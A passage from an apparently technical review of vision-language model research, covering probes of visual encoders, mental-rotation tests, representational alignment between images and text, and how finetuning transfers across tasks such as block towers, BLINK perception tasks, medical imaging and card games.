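where p_i is the share of answers that name option i and q_i is the share of questions for which i is correct. On matching object parts, the distance fell from 0.337 to 0.078 after decoder training, but rose to about 0.39 after training either of the other two parts. Learning ten extra prompt vectors from 1,000 examples helped only a little, so unclear wording is unlikely to be the main problem.

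### Does the connecting network lose the information?

Fu and colleagues also applied their readouts to the visual tokens after the connecting network and at each layer of the decoder. Accuracy mostly held up, though for DINOv2 it fell sharply at the decoder's last layer on two tasks. Earlier, *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported at least 99.47% accuracy for probes before and after the connecting network in two small VLMs, on simple tasks with two circles or crossing lines. In these cases, the connecting network can't be what stops the models from answering correctly.

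A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Fan and colleagues used a probe to read arrow directions from the output of LLaVA-1.5's connecting network. The probe did worse than the model itself, so it must have missed information that was still there.

A readout can also supply information of its own, as *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The paper examines the scores that CLIP-type models use to match images with captions. When two captions described opposite left–right relations, CLIP chose the correct one 49.64% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then located each object from the image patches whose vectors best matched its name, and subtracted one object's average position from the other's. If a dog is centred at 0.3 of the image's width and a cat at 0.7, the difference is −0.4, so the dog is on the left. This method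 did much better than the original scores, without any training.

Li and colleagues conclude that the frozen encoder retains the direction, but the encoder's vectors were only needed to identify which patches showed a dog and which a cat. The program already had each patch's position, and it subtracted the positions to get the direction.

### Rotated shapes inside vision encoders

None of these readouts tests whether an encoder can tell a rotated shape from its mirror image, the distinction that Shepard and Metzler used. *Large Vision Models can solve mental rotation problems* tests this without a language decoder, using four families of encoder: CLIP, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and a Google encoder trained to classify photographs.

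The researchers created seven sets of 20,000 image pairs. Two showed figures made of blocks, three showed strings of characters, and two showed fruit on a table. In half of each set the second image showed the same thing from a different angle, and in the other half it showed the mirrored version. For every layer of every encoder, the researchers averaged the patch vectors of each image and trained a small network to classify the pairs. The network transformed both vectors in the same way and used the absolute difference between the results,

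|g(z₁) − g(z₂)|.

Unlike the SERGE probe, this one can compare the images. It is also more powerful, since g is nonlinear and the researchers trained it on about 16,000 pairs at a time.

The results depended on the task and the layer:

- **Blocks seen from the same height.** Every encoder contained usable information at some layer, most often in the middle.
- **Blocks seen from any direction.** Only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, and only around layers 18 and 19.
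- **Fruit on a table.** Early and middle layers worked well, but most encoders lost the information towards the end. DINOv3 was the exception.
- **Strings of characters.** All four families had the information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it to the last.

Where an encoder succeeded with the simpler block figures, its vectors also changed in an orderly way. As a figure turned through 360°, the vectors from layer 16 of the largest DINO models traced a smooth loop when plotted in two dimensions, but those from layer 3 did not.

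The decline in later layers matters for VLMs because the decoder usually receives vectors from the end of the encoder, so information lost in those layers doesn't reach it. Part of the problem with rotating solid objects may therefore be missing information. Letters rotated on the page are different, since CLIP kept the distinction between rotated and mirrored text through its final layer.

Even so, the small network could succeed on text without matching one string with another. The same characters recur throughout the training pairs, so it could learn what a mirrored R looks like and check each image for it. The artificial font doesn't prevent this, because its characters recur too. The block figures vary from pair to pair, so they are the better test, and most encoders had trouble with them.

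The training method seems to matter, but it isn't clear why. Google's encoder learned from pictures that were sometimes flipped left to right but kept the same label, which would encourage it to ignore mirroring. That can't fully explain its weak results, because DINOv3 also trained on flipped pictures and did best.

### Can a linear map connect images and words?

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) offer a more ambitious explanation in *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference. They argue that no linear map can align a model's representations of images with its representations of language. They expect larger models to have the same trouble, because images and text contain different information. They are arguing against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that good enough models converge on the same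 representation of the world whatever data they learn from.

A longer paper from October, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026), sets out the mathematics. Let v_X be the image vector for a concept X and w_X its word vector. A linear map T that turns every v_X into the matching w_X exists exactly when every relation

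Σ a_X v_X = 0

among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors. Analogies are relations of this kind. If king − queen = man − woman holds for the images, it has to hold for the words.

In a test of 15,455 analogies over 746 concepts, text models placed the right concept among their ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, and vision models did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that no linear map preserves the concepts.

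That conclusion goes too far, because the condition works in only one direction. It forbids analogies that hold for images but fail for words, and the experiment mostly found the reverse. Suppose the image vectors are

king (1, 0, 0, 0), queen (0, 1, 0, 0), man (0, 0, 1, 0), woman (0, 0, 0, 1),

which form no analogy, and the word vectors are

king (2, 2), queen (2, 1), man (1, 2), woman (1, 1),

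which do. The matrix

T = [ 2 2 1 1 ; 2 1 2 1 ]

turns each image vector into the right word vector. The missing visual analogies therefore count against a linear map from words to images, but a VLM's connecting network goes from images to words. Gideoni and colleagues also found that pairs of images and pairs of their captions differ in how similar they are. By their own theorem, this rules out only linear maps that preserve distances.

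A map that fits known concepts could be little more than a lookup table, so their experiment with withheld concepts is better evidence. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a vision encoder that had learned only from images, and removed all paired image-text examples of certain concepts, such as pizza. The encoder and the language model had each learned these concepts. The VLM named them in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when its training included the paired examples. In a much smaller model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

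The model seems to fail mainly at naming objects. It described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which fits but was scored as a miss. Some information about the pizza's appearance had evidently reached the decoder. Matching a letter with its rotated copy shouldn't require a name, since the decoder could compare the visual tokens with each other.

Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders. Versions whose image and text representations were more alike (better aligned) tended to do better on four benchmarks of known VLM failures, including one of simple geometric tasks. The correlation was close to zero on a set of visual puzzles about shapes and on a benchmark of spatial reasoning. Poor alignment may therefore contribute to some errors in perceiving shapes, but these results give little evidence that it causes errors in spatial reasoning. The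 researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that better alignment reduces the failures.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), also from October, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It proves that models trained separately on images and text can learn the same representation up to a rotation, which is a linear map. The proof assumes that both kinds of data depict one world and that their training pairs link the same states of it. Gideoni and colleagues' examples suggest that ordinary captions don't meet this condition, since two very different photographs can have almost the same caption.

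### When does a model use what a probe can find?

An image's pixels contain everything the encoder could extract from it, and a powerful enough classifier could recover a letter's angle from them. Finding information in a vector is therefore useful evidence only if a simple probe can recover it, and even then the decoder may be unable to do the same calculation. Researchers train the probe on the exact question being tested, while the VLM has to answer with whatever it learned from general training.

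Wang and colleagues narrowed this gap in their study of objects on a turntable. They applied a linear probe to the vector from which the model produces its answer. The model's output layer also makes a linear calculation on that vector, so the probe and the output layer differ only in their weights. They trained the probes on some objects and tested them on others.

| Question | Probe on the vision encoder | Probe on the vector before the answer | Gap between that probe and the model |
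|---|---|---|---|
| Did the object rotate? | 98.0–98.6 | 100.0 | both near the ceiling |
| Small, medium or large rotation? | 28.0–30.2 | 15.4–31.5 | 17.3–19.2 |
| Which of nine angles? | 15.0–20.1 | 13.0–15.7 | 0.4–1.4 |

*Range over three models, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.*

On approximate size, the probe did much better than the model using the same vector, so the model left available information unused. The probe's score of 30 still means only about 53% correct on a three-way question. On the exact angle, the probe was hardly better than the model, which suggests that most of that information was missing or in a form that a linear readout can't extract. Probes trained on random labels as a check scored slightly below zero on approximate size, so the original probes hadn't just found patterns in noise.

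Wang and colleagues then tested whether the recovered information could improve the answers. Their method, RotationCue, trains a small extra network on other pictures of objects to read the rotation from layer 8 of the vision encoder. It writes the result into the prompt as text and leaves the VLM's weights unchanged. The average score over the eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points in the three models. The encoders therefore held information that the decoders could use once it was in words. But the extra network compared the two views, so the experiment doesn't show that the decoder could have done this itself.

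A stricter test is to finetune the VLM and see whether it starts to use the information. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the slant of surfaces covered in dots, where the only clue is how the dots shrink and flatten. The models mostly answered with a few fixed values such as 0° and 45°, although simple readouts could recover the slant from the visual tokens that the connecting network produced. The researchers then applied LoRA to the attention layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which combine information from different tokens. The model's average error on new images fell from 48.3° to 4.7°, and the number of different answers it gave over 400 images rose from 3 to 171. Its answers still clustered at certain angles after 100 passes through the training images.

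## Does finetuning on one visual task help on another?

Finetuning usually improves a VLM on the task it is trained on, though sometimes only partly. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to recognise upside-down photographs but not to tell which way a sideways one was turned. The effect on other tasks is harder to predict. Models trained to judge towers of blocks did no better on a closely related question about pyramids, yet a large model trained on any one of 13 perception tasks improved on most of the others. Much of that wider improvement probably has a more mundane cause than a general visual skill.

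### Towers and pyramids

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues chose two tasks that rely on the same physics. They used a physics engine to make pictures of coloured blocks in a plain grey room, an environment they call *Cubeworld*. In the tower task, the model sees a stack of two to seven blocks and must say whether it will fall. In the pyramid task, it sees 3, 6, 10 or 15 blocks, one of them red, and must say whether any others would fall if the red one were not there.

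One rule covers every tower. Number the blocks from the bottom, and let x_j be the centre of block j, w_j its width, and X_j the centre of mass of everything above it. Considering only left and right, the tower stands if

|X_j − x_j| < w_j / 2

for every block except the top one. A two-block tower needs one such check and a seven-block tower needs six. The smallest pyramid also needs just one, because removing one of its two bottom blocks leaves a two-block tower.

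The researchers finetuned the 2-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2-VL on 10,000 pictures labelled with the correct answers. Separate copies trained on towers of 2–4 blocks, towers of 5–7 blocks, small pyramids and large pyramids. Joint models trained on 5,000 pictures from each task. The researchers scored answers by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so a model couldn't fail by replying in the wrong format.

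The untrained models performed at about chance. After finetuning, the 7B models scored between 61% and 91% on new pictures of the sizes they had trained on. The four tests gave these results for models trained on towers of 2–4 blocks:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New towers of 2–4 blocks | 68% to 83% |
| Towers of 5–7 blocks | Lower as height increased, but above the untrained model |
| Photographs of real towers of 2–4 blocks | Above chance only for four-block towers |
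| Pyramids | No useful improvement |

These models did well on new pictures, so they had not just memorised the ones they were trained on. They had also learned something that applied to taller towers. Models trained on towers of 5–7 blocks did no better on those heights than models trained on 2–4. Tall towers may be poor training examples because they are hard to judge. People scored 62%, 71% and 68% on towers of two, three and four blocks, and 65%, 58% and 56% on towers of five, six and seven.

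The photograph test is less precise than the others because it has only 100 pictures. An even split would leave about 33 for each tower height, with a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points. This sample is too small to say much about why results were better for four-block towers than for shorter ones.

The failure on pyramids is more informative because both tasks used the same style of picture and the same two answers, and in both "Yes" meant that something would fall. If finetuning on towers had only taught the models to answer such questions sensibly, it should have helped with pyramids too. Training on pyramids didn't help with towers either, even though judging a pyramid requires judging whether the remaining blocks are stable.

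The joint models did well on both tasks, only slightly worse than the specialists. A 7B model therefore has enough capacity for both, but it could have learned a separate rule for each kind of picture. One way to test for shared understanding is to check whether adding pyramids to the training lets a model learn towers from fewer examples. On photographs, the joint models still failed at some heights, though the researchers conclude that these models transferred somewhat better than the specialists. The paper's final version, *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, restricts its negative conclusion to "task-specific" finetuning.

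The specialists could have relied on a shortcut, such as how far a tower leans, that works for towers of several heights but not for pyramids. They could also have learned a sound rule for towers without learning to imagine a block missing. Either explanation would account for the same failure, but neither would be much evidence about the model before finetuning.

People averaged 63% on towers and about 72% on pyramids, so the finetuned models did at least as well as the average person on short towers. But nobody trained people on thousands of towers with the correct answers and then tested them on pyramids. Psychologists have good reasons to think people have general intuitions about falling objects, but this experiment doesn't measure how much practice on one task would help them on the other.

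All the models were also small, with weights stored at reduced precision, and the researchers used only one finetuning method. Larger models or different training might transfer better.

### Do the models make the same mistakes as people?

Two models with the same accuracy may fail on different pictures, so Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also measured whether models and people tended to be right and wrong about the same pictures. They used Cohen's κ. SpinBench used κ to correct accuracy for guessing, but here it corrects the agreement between two observers for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

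Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a person 65% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% of pictures and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.35 = 7%. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong have given the same answer, so the expected agreement is 59%. If they actually agree on 66% of the pictures,

κ = (0.66 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.17.

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than the accuracies predict. In this example, κ cannot reach its maximum of 1. Even if the person got every picture wrong that the model did, the two would agree on only 85% of pictures, which gives a κ of about 0.63.

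The table shows the average κ between 7B models and individual people.

| Training | Towers | Photographs | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of 2–4 blocks, correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Towers of 2–4 blocks, people's answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Pyramids of 3 and 6 blocks, correct answers | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

For the middle row, the researchers collected one person's answer to each of the 10,000 training pictures and used it in place of the correct one. Only 63.5% of these answers were correct. The model still learned to judge stability, and was only slightly less accurate than the model trained on correct answers.

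Random mistakes in the training answers would explain part of this. If every picture has a 63.5% chance of a correct label, the correct answer is still the best prediction for each picture, and the model will learn it from enough examples. But people's mistakes weren't all random. The model's agreement with people rose from 0.17 to 0.35, so it must have learned some of the errors that people tend to share.

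Finetuning on people's answers also improved the model's accuracy on photographs, even though many of those answers were wrong. The pictures and the starting model were the same as in the earlier finetuning on correct answers, so what the correct answers taught the model to look for must explain at least part of its earlier failure on photographs. Perhaps people judge by something visible in both kinds of picture, such as an obvious lean, while training on correct answers also teaches the model to use tiny details of the computer graphics. The researchers didn't test this.

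Other projects have had more success transferring from simulated to real scenes. *Physics Context Builders* (2025) finetuned small VLMs to write detailed descriptions of simulated physical scenes, which a larger model then used to answer questions. The small models also worked on real scenes. *SpatialBlock* (2026) reports that training on synthetic block-stacking problems improved both three-dimensional reasoning and performance on real-world visual tasks. Training on computer-generated blocks evidently doesn't in itself prevent transfer.

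### Judging a tower and steadying it

A newer paper from the same group, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), used tasks that are even more closely related. In its towers, every block was perfectly aligned except the top one. How far that block sticks out determines both whether the tower falls and how far to push the block back. In other pictures, a loose block lay on the floor beside the tower, and the model had to move it sideways, or sideways and up, to build a taller tower.

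The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on each task. The score for judging stability runs up to 1, and the score for moving a block up to 20. A move that leaves the tower stable earns

20 × e^(−d²),

where d is the distance from the best position. Poor moves and unusable answers can score below zero.

| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to move top block | Trained to move floor block sideways | Trained to move floor block sideways and up |
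|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Moving top block | 12.17 | 20.00 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Moving floor block sideways | −0.37 | −0.26 | 20.00 | 19.32 |
| Moving floor block sideways and up | −0.76 | −0.58 | −5.00 | 19.86 |

*Average scores after supervised finetuning. Guessing would score 0.5 on stability.*

The models learned the tasks they were finetuned on almost perfectly, but mostly failed on the others. The best transfer result, 19.32, came from a model finetuned on moving a block in two directions and tested on moving it in one, which is part of the task it had already learned.

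Part of the 12.17 in the second row may require no judgement about how far to move the block, because a model that left every top block in place would still earn a reward on each tower that was already stable. The transfer from judging to moving may therefore be less substantial than it looks.

One of the worst scores, an average of −5.00, comes from the answer format rather than a failure of physics. A score of −5 is the penalty for an unusable answer, so the model never gave a usable one. It had learned to reply with one number, and the new task required two. The model trained on top blocks had a subtler problem with floor blocks, which had to move further and so needed larger numbers. The task was otherwise the same. The model had apparently learned which numbers to give for small distances, but not how numbers relate to distance in general.

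Reinforcement learning gave similarly uneven results, although it increased transfer from moving the top block to judging stability (from 0.62 to 0.79).

The researchers also found that linear probes could easily recover both the tower's stability and the top block's position from the models' internal vectors, even before finetuning, but the models didn't use this information on new tasks. However, the researchers point out that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to reveal whether these towers are stable, so both the probes and the finetuned models may have picked up that cue. On the 100 photographs of real towers, the model trained to judge stability was right only 59% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 69%, which includes chance accuracy.

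A model may have learned something useful for a new task even if its score on that task doesn't rise. To check for this, the researchers took a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to move top blocks and briefly trained it to judge stability. It learned to judge stability in fewer steps than the original model did, so the earlier training had helped, although the benefit could have been familiarity with the pictures rather than knowledge of balance. Training another copy to name the colour of the top block, and then to judge stability, would distinguish between these explanations.

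Training a model on more tasks didn't necessarily let it combine them. One copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned through reinforcement learning to move floor blocks sideways, and then to judge towers with a displaced top block. It kept both abilities but couldn't move the top block, although it had practised sideways moves and seen pictures of such towers.

### Transfer between 13 perception tasks

In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of tasks than block towers. They used 13 tasks from the BLINK benchmark, including counting, judging depth, solving jigsaws and matching points between pictures. They finetuned Qwen2.5-VL on one task at a time with LoRA, then tested it on all 13. They did this with models of 3, 7 and 32 billion weights, using four random seeds.

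A gain of three points means more on a task where the model already scores 90% than on one where it scores 40%. The researchers therefore report the *Perfection Gap Factor* (PGF), the share of the remaining gap that finetuning closes:

PGF = (A_after − A_before) / (U − A_before),

where A is accuracy on the tested task and U is the highest achievable accuracy, which they set at 100% in the main experiments. They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the ceiling is 95%, going from 90% to 93% gives a PGF of 0.60, while going from 40% to 50% gives only 0.18. A fall gives a negative PGF. (The paper's own example of a fall, from 98% to 97% with a ceiling of 99%, should give −1, not the printed −0.50.)

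PGF can never exceed 1, but it can fall far below −1 when the starting score is high. Training the 7B model to locate objects lowered its accuracy on visual similarity from about 85% to 56.5%, a PGF of −1.94. The same drop in percentage points from a starting score of 62% would give a PGF of about −0.75.

Sachdeva and colleagues summarise the effect of each training task by multiplying the average of its positive PGFs by 1 − e^(−p/13), where p is the number of tasks that improved. This favours training that helps with many tasks. They do the same for negative effects.

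| Model | Average positive transfer | Average negative transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 4.1 | −3.2 |
| 7B | 4.3 | −8.0 |
| 32B | 12.0 | −2.5 |

*Scores × 100, averaged over the 13 training tasks, calculated from the paper's supplement.*

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that positive transfer grows with model size because larger models can learn more general features. But nearly all of the growth is between the 7B and 32B models, and the detailed scores suggest another reason for it.

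In the 32B model, performance on nine of the 13 tasks improved or stayed level whichever other task the model was finetuned on, while performance on the other four nearly always got worse. The direction of the change therefore depended almost entirely on the task being tested. The paper describes the nine as a "positive clique", a group of tasks that all help one another, and the other four as a negative one. But a general effect of finetuning that helps on some tests and hurts on others would produce the same groups.

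The starting scores support the same conclusion. The figures in the supplement to *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* imply that the 32B model began at about 62% on visual similarity, well below the 7B model's 85%. After training on any of the other 12 tasks, it scored between 83% and 88%. On matching painting styles, the 32B model began at about 50%, the level of guessing, while the 7B model began at 65%. Training on any other task raised the 32B model's score to between 68% and 78%.

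Counting, jigsaws and depth probably don't all teach the same missing skill of comparing paintings. More likely, the 32B model could already do these tasks but answered the multiple-choice questions badly, and practice with any such questions helped. Finetuning on multiple-choice questions without images would be a good test of this. If scores rose by as much, the gains wouldn't be evidence of visual transfer.

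But some of the transfer seems specific to the tasks. The clearest case is visual correspondence, which means finding the same point in two pictures of one scene.

| Trained on | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence itself | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Semantic correspondence (matching parts of similar objects) | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Functional correspondence (matching parts with the same function) | −0.03 | −0.78 | 0.27 |
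| Counting | 0.15 | −0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object localisation | −0.04 | −1.04 | 0.22 |

*PGF on visual correspondence.*

Semantic correspondence was the most helpful other task to train on at every model size. In the 7B model, training on it raised accuracy from about 69% to 84%, while training on any of the other 11 tasks lowered accuracy. Functional correspondence uses the same arrangement of marked points, so practice with the layout can't easily explain the difference. But it is an imperfect control, because training on functional correspondence barely improved accuracy even on that task.

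Training on semantic correspondence improved visual correspondence, but training on visual correspondence had almost no effect on semantic correspondence in the 3B and 32B models and made the 7B model worse at it. One possible reason is that matching the pedals of two different bicycles requires most of the skills needed to match one pedal across two photographs, but the reverse isn't true.

Sachdeva and colleagues also used the PGF to choose training data. For each of four target tasks, they trained the 7B model on a mixture of the other tasks that had helped that target most. These mixtures beat random ones, and on jigsaws and object localisation they also beat training on the target task itself. The researchers call this result preliminary. If they chose the mixtures using the same questions as in the final test, the comparison would favour their method.

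Tests on another model and on video give limited support for the wider pattern. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, finetuning on visual similarity, art style or jigsaws again helped with the other two. On questions about videos of indoor scenes, most PGFs for the 3B and 7B models were between −0.1 and 0.1, so finetuning on still images usually made little difference.

### Does medical training help with medical images?

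Medical VLMs test transfer on a larger scale, because developers train a general model on many medical images and texts, hoping to improve its performance across a whole field. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, LLaVA-Med and Google's MedGemma, with their general counterparts, LLaVA and Gemma. The tasks were to detect brain tumours in MRI scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in skin images, and invasive breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images and six versions of the question.

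McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical finetuning brings no consistent benefit. On brain tumours, MedGemma scored 83 against Gemma's 70, but LLaVA-Med scored only 25 against LLaVA's 66. On breast cancer, MedGemma's 38 was lower than Gemma's score. These are F1 scores, averaged over the questions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

with refusals to answer counted as errors and the result multiplied by 100.

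F1 is misleading here because it favours models that answer "yes". On 50 positive and 50 negative images, a model that always answers "yes" scores 67, one that guesses at random scores about 50, and one that always answers "no" scores 0, although all three are right about half the time. LLaVA-Med classified exactly 50% of the chest X-rays correctly with every question, and its F1 was always 0 or 67, so for each question it must have given the same answer to every X-ray.

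The measure also understates MedGemma's advantage on pneumonia. MedGemma's average F1 was only about five points higher than Gemma's, but its average accuracy was 70%, compared with Gemma's 45%. Part of that gap came from Gemma's refusals. When asked directly whether pneumonia was present, Gemma refused to answer for 84 of the 100 X-rays and was right about 15 of the remaining 16. Medical training may have made MedGemma more likely to answer as well as better at reading X-rays.

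The order of the answer options also had a large effect on MedGemma. With "Pneumonia" as option A and "No Pneumonia" as option B, it classified 56% of the X-rays correctly. With the options reversed, it classified 75% correctly. The published scores imply that it detected 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases in the first version and 25 in the second, with no false alarms in either. As with the rotated letters, a low score partly reflected a tendency to answer that the image didn't match the description.

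This tendency to refuse affects the comparison across all four diseases. When the prompt ended with a short instruction to answer in one word, MedGemma was right 68% of the time and Gemma 45%. Without that instruction, MedGemma refused much more often, and its accuracy fell to 36% while Gemma's stayed at 45%. Medical training therefore appeared to help only when the prompt included the instruction.

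McLaughlin and colleagues also had the models describe each image and asked GPT-5.1 to make the diagnosis from the description alone. On pneumonia, Gemma's descriptions led to an F1 of 65 and MedGemma's to 64, so the medical model's descriptions were no more useful. Breast cancer diagnosis stayed near chance for all the models, which suggests that the descriptions left out the relevant details.

The LLaVA comparison is weaker evidence about finetuning than the Gemma one because it used version 1.6 of LLaVA and version 1.5 of LLaVA-Med, which may differ in more than their medical training. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) has a similar problem. It found that general models beat medical ones of the same size on all five kinds of image, but one of its pairs was MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, which come from different companies.

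*KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a test based on illustrated questions from the Korean medical licensing exam, allows better comparisons because it pairs each medical model with the general model it was built from.

| General model | Medical model | General score | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-7B | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Lingshu-32B | 63.0 | 66.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MedGemma-4B | 34.3 | 34.4 |
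| Gemma-3-4B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | 34.3 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B | 57.3 | 56.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The two small MedGemma models started from the same general model, Gemma-3-4B, but only the revised version improved. The first version therefore failed because of the details of its training, not because of a limit on what Gemma-3-4B could learn.

Training can also improve the information in a model's internal vectors without improving its answers. *MedProb* (2026) found that probes answered medical questions more accurately from MedGemma-4B's vectors than from the general 4B model's, especially in the deeper layers. The larger MedGemma had no clear advantage. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) reports that supervised medical finetuning made classes of medical image easier to separate using the vision encoder's vectors.

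Medical models did beat general ones on *LoMeVQA* (2026), which asks about changes in a patient's images over time, but the best medical model scored only about 55% on classifying how a condition had progressed. In the same paper, finetuning one model on all the tasks worked about as well as finetuning a separate model for each, which was also the result with towers and pyramids.

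## When does finetuning carry over to new material?

Finetuning on towers of blocks didn't help models with pyramids, but a model trained on a thousand pairs of squiggles learned to match mazes it had never seen. Some researchers attribute such differences to the training method, arguing that reinforcement learning (RL) teaches general skills while supervised finetuning (SFT) leads models to memorise. Others have reproduced the failures of SFT and removed many of them by changing only the training data.

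### From squiggles to mazes

Shahgir and colleagues taught models names for squiggles, and also trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles of 30 random points each. They tested the models on new squiggles with 20 to 100 points, and on mazes, whose straight walls and right angles look nothing like squiggles.

| Test shapes | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
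|---|---|---|
| New squiggles, 20 points | 36.7 → 100 | 36.1 → 100 |
| New squiggles, 30 points | 28.8 → 98.7 | 31.9 → 98.7 |
| New squiggles, 50 points | 25.9 → 76.1 | 27.2 → 82.7 |
| New squiggles, 100 points | 28.7 → 61.4 | 27.0 → 63.2 |
| Mazes, grid size 4 | 34.2 → 99.4 | 37.3 → 99.1 |
| Mazes, grid size 6 | 25.9 → 82.2 | 28.6 → 97.1 |
| Mazes, grid size 10 | 24.0 → 62.8 | 28.0 → 81.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent, before → after finetuning. Guessing would give 25%.*

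Memorised shapes can't explain these results, because Qwen did almost as well on new squiggles as on the ones from its training (99.3%). Learned names can't explain them either, because nobody had taught the models names for the squiggles, and a label for a squiggle wouldn't fit a maze. The logit lens also gives some evidence against the possibility that the model invented a label for each new shape. The Qwen model trained on matching matched squiggles more accurately than the copy that had learned ordinary names (98.7% against 86.0%), even though its visual tokens gave less distinct sets of words. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the model trained on matching had learned to compare the shapes directly.

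The complexity of the shapes limited this skill more than their family did. Qwen was almost perfect on small mazes but scored only 61.4% on squiggles with 100 points. The finest details of these squiggles may be too small for the visual tokens to preserve. Alternatively, training on squiggles of a single complexity may have taught the models to compare only coarse features, such as the outline. Training another copy on squiggles of mixed complexity would help distinguish these explanations.

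Finetuning on squiggles also helped with photographs. Averaged over known and unknown items, Qwen gained 16 points on faces and 10.7 on parts of objects, while Gemma gained 8.7 and 5.8.

| Qwen3-VL-2B | Before, direct answer | Before, chain of thought | After, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known faces | 77.1 | 59.2 | 89.8 |
| Unknown faces | 41.1 | 37.4 | 60.4 |
| Named object parts | 36.6 | 57.4 | 52.3 |
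| Unnamed object parts | 32.4 | 42.2 | 38.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The results on faces are better evidence that a skill transferred than those on object parts, because on faces the finetuned model beat both of the original model's scores. On object parts, the finetuned model answering directly still did worse than the original model reasoning in writing. It also improved more on named parts (15.7 points) than on unnamed ones (5.7), although a skill that doesn't depend on names should help at least as much with unnamed parts. These tests use the same lettered options as the training, so some of the gain could come from practice at finding the marks and answering with a letter.

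Shahgir and colleagues therefore added a test without options, in which Qwen described small differences between two computer-generated scenes. Another language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 10. The average grade rose from 4.5 to 5.1, and the share of descriptions graded 8 or higher rose from 24.7% to 33.1%. Practice with letters can't explain this improvement, but practice at looking at two images together might. Training a copy of Qwen on a different two-image task would test that.

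### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues reported a sharp contrast between supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). They trained Meta's VLM Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed either the rules or the images.

In the first task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model sees four cards, as text or as a picture, and must use each value exactly once in a calculation that makes 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, so a jack, a queen and two 2s could give 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. The test then changed the rule so that they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the same cards needed a different solution, such as 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2. In the second task, V-IRL, the model navigates real city streets. It learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use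 "left" and "right" instead.

The researchers changed the images by training on black cards and testing on red ones, or by training on routes in New York and testing in other cities. Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation.

| Task | What changed | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | Values of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
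| Cards, as images | Values of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | Direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | Direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, as images | Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, with images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

*Accuracy on the changed version, in per cent. The rows with new direction words count single steps, and the last row counts whole routes.*

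RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the sizes of the changes vary widely. Under the new card rule, RL added only about three points. The scores for new cities are all multiples of 1/18, which suggests that the test had 18 routes. SFT would then have reduced the number of successful routes from three to two, while RL raised it to 14, an increase too large to be chance.

RL also made the model better at reading the cards, while more SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model neglected the cards during SFT because each token in the training answers adds to the penalty, and many more tokens were reasoning than card names. With SFT, the model also struggled to learn the image version of the card game under the original rule, even in ten further runs with different settings. Its low scores on the changed image versions therefore partly reflect a failure to learn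 the original task.

The title overstates how separate the two methods were, since the experiment compares more SFT with SFT followed by RL. When the researchers skipped the initial SFT, every RL run on the text version of the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies that earned no useful reward. RL also couldn't undo the damage when they started from a model with too much SFT.

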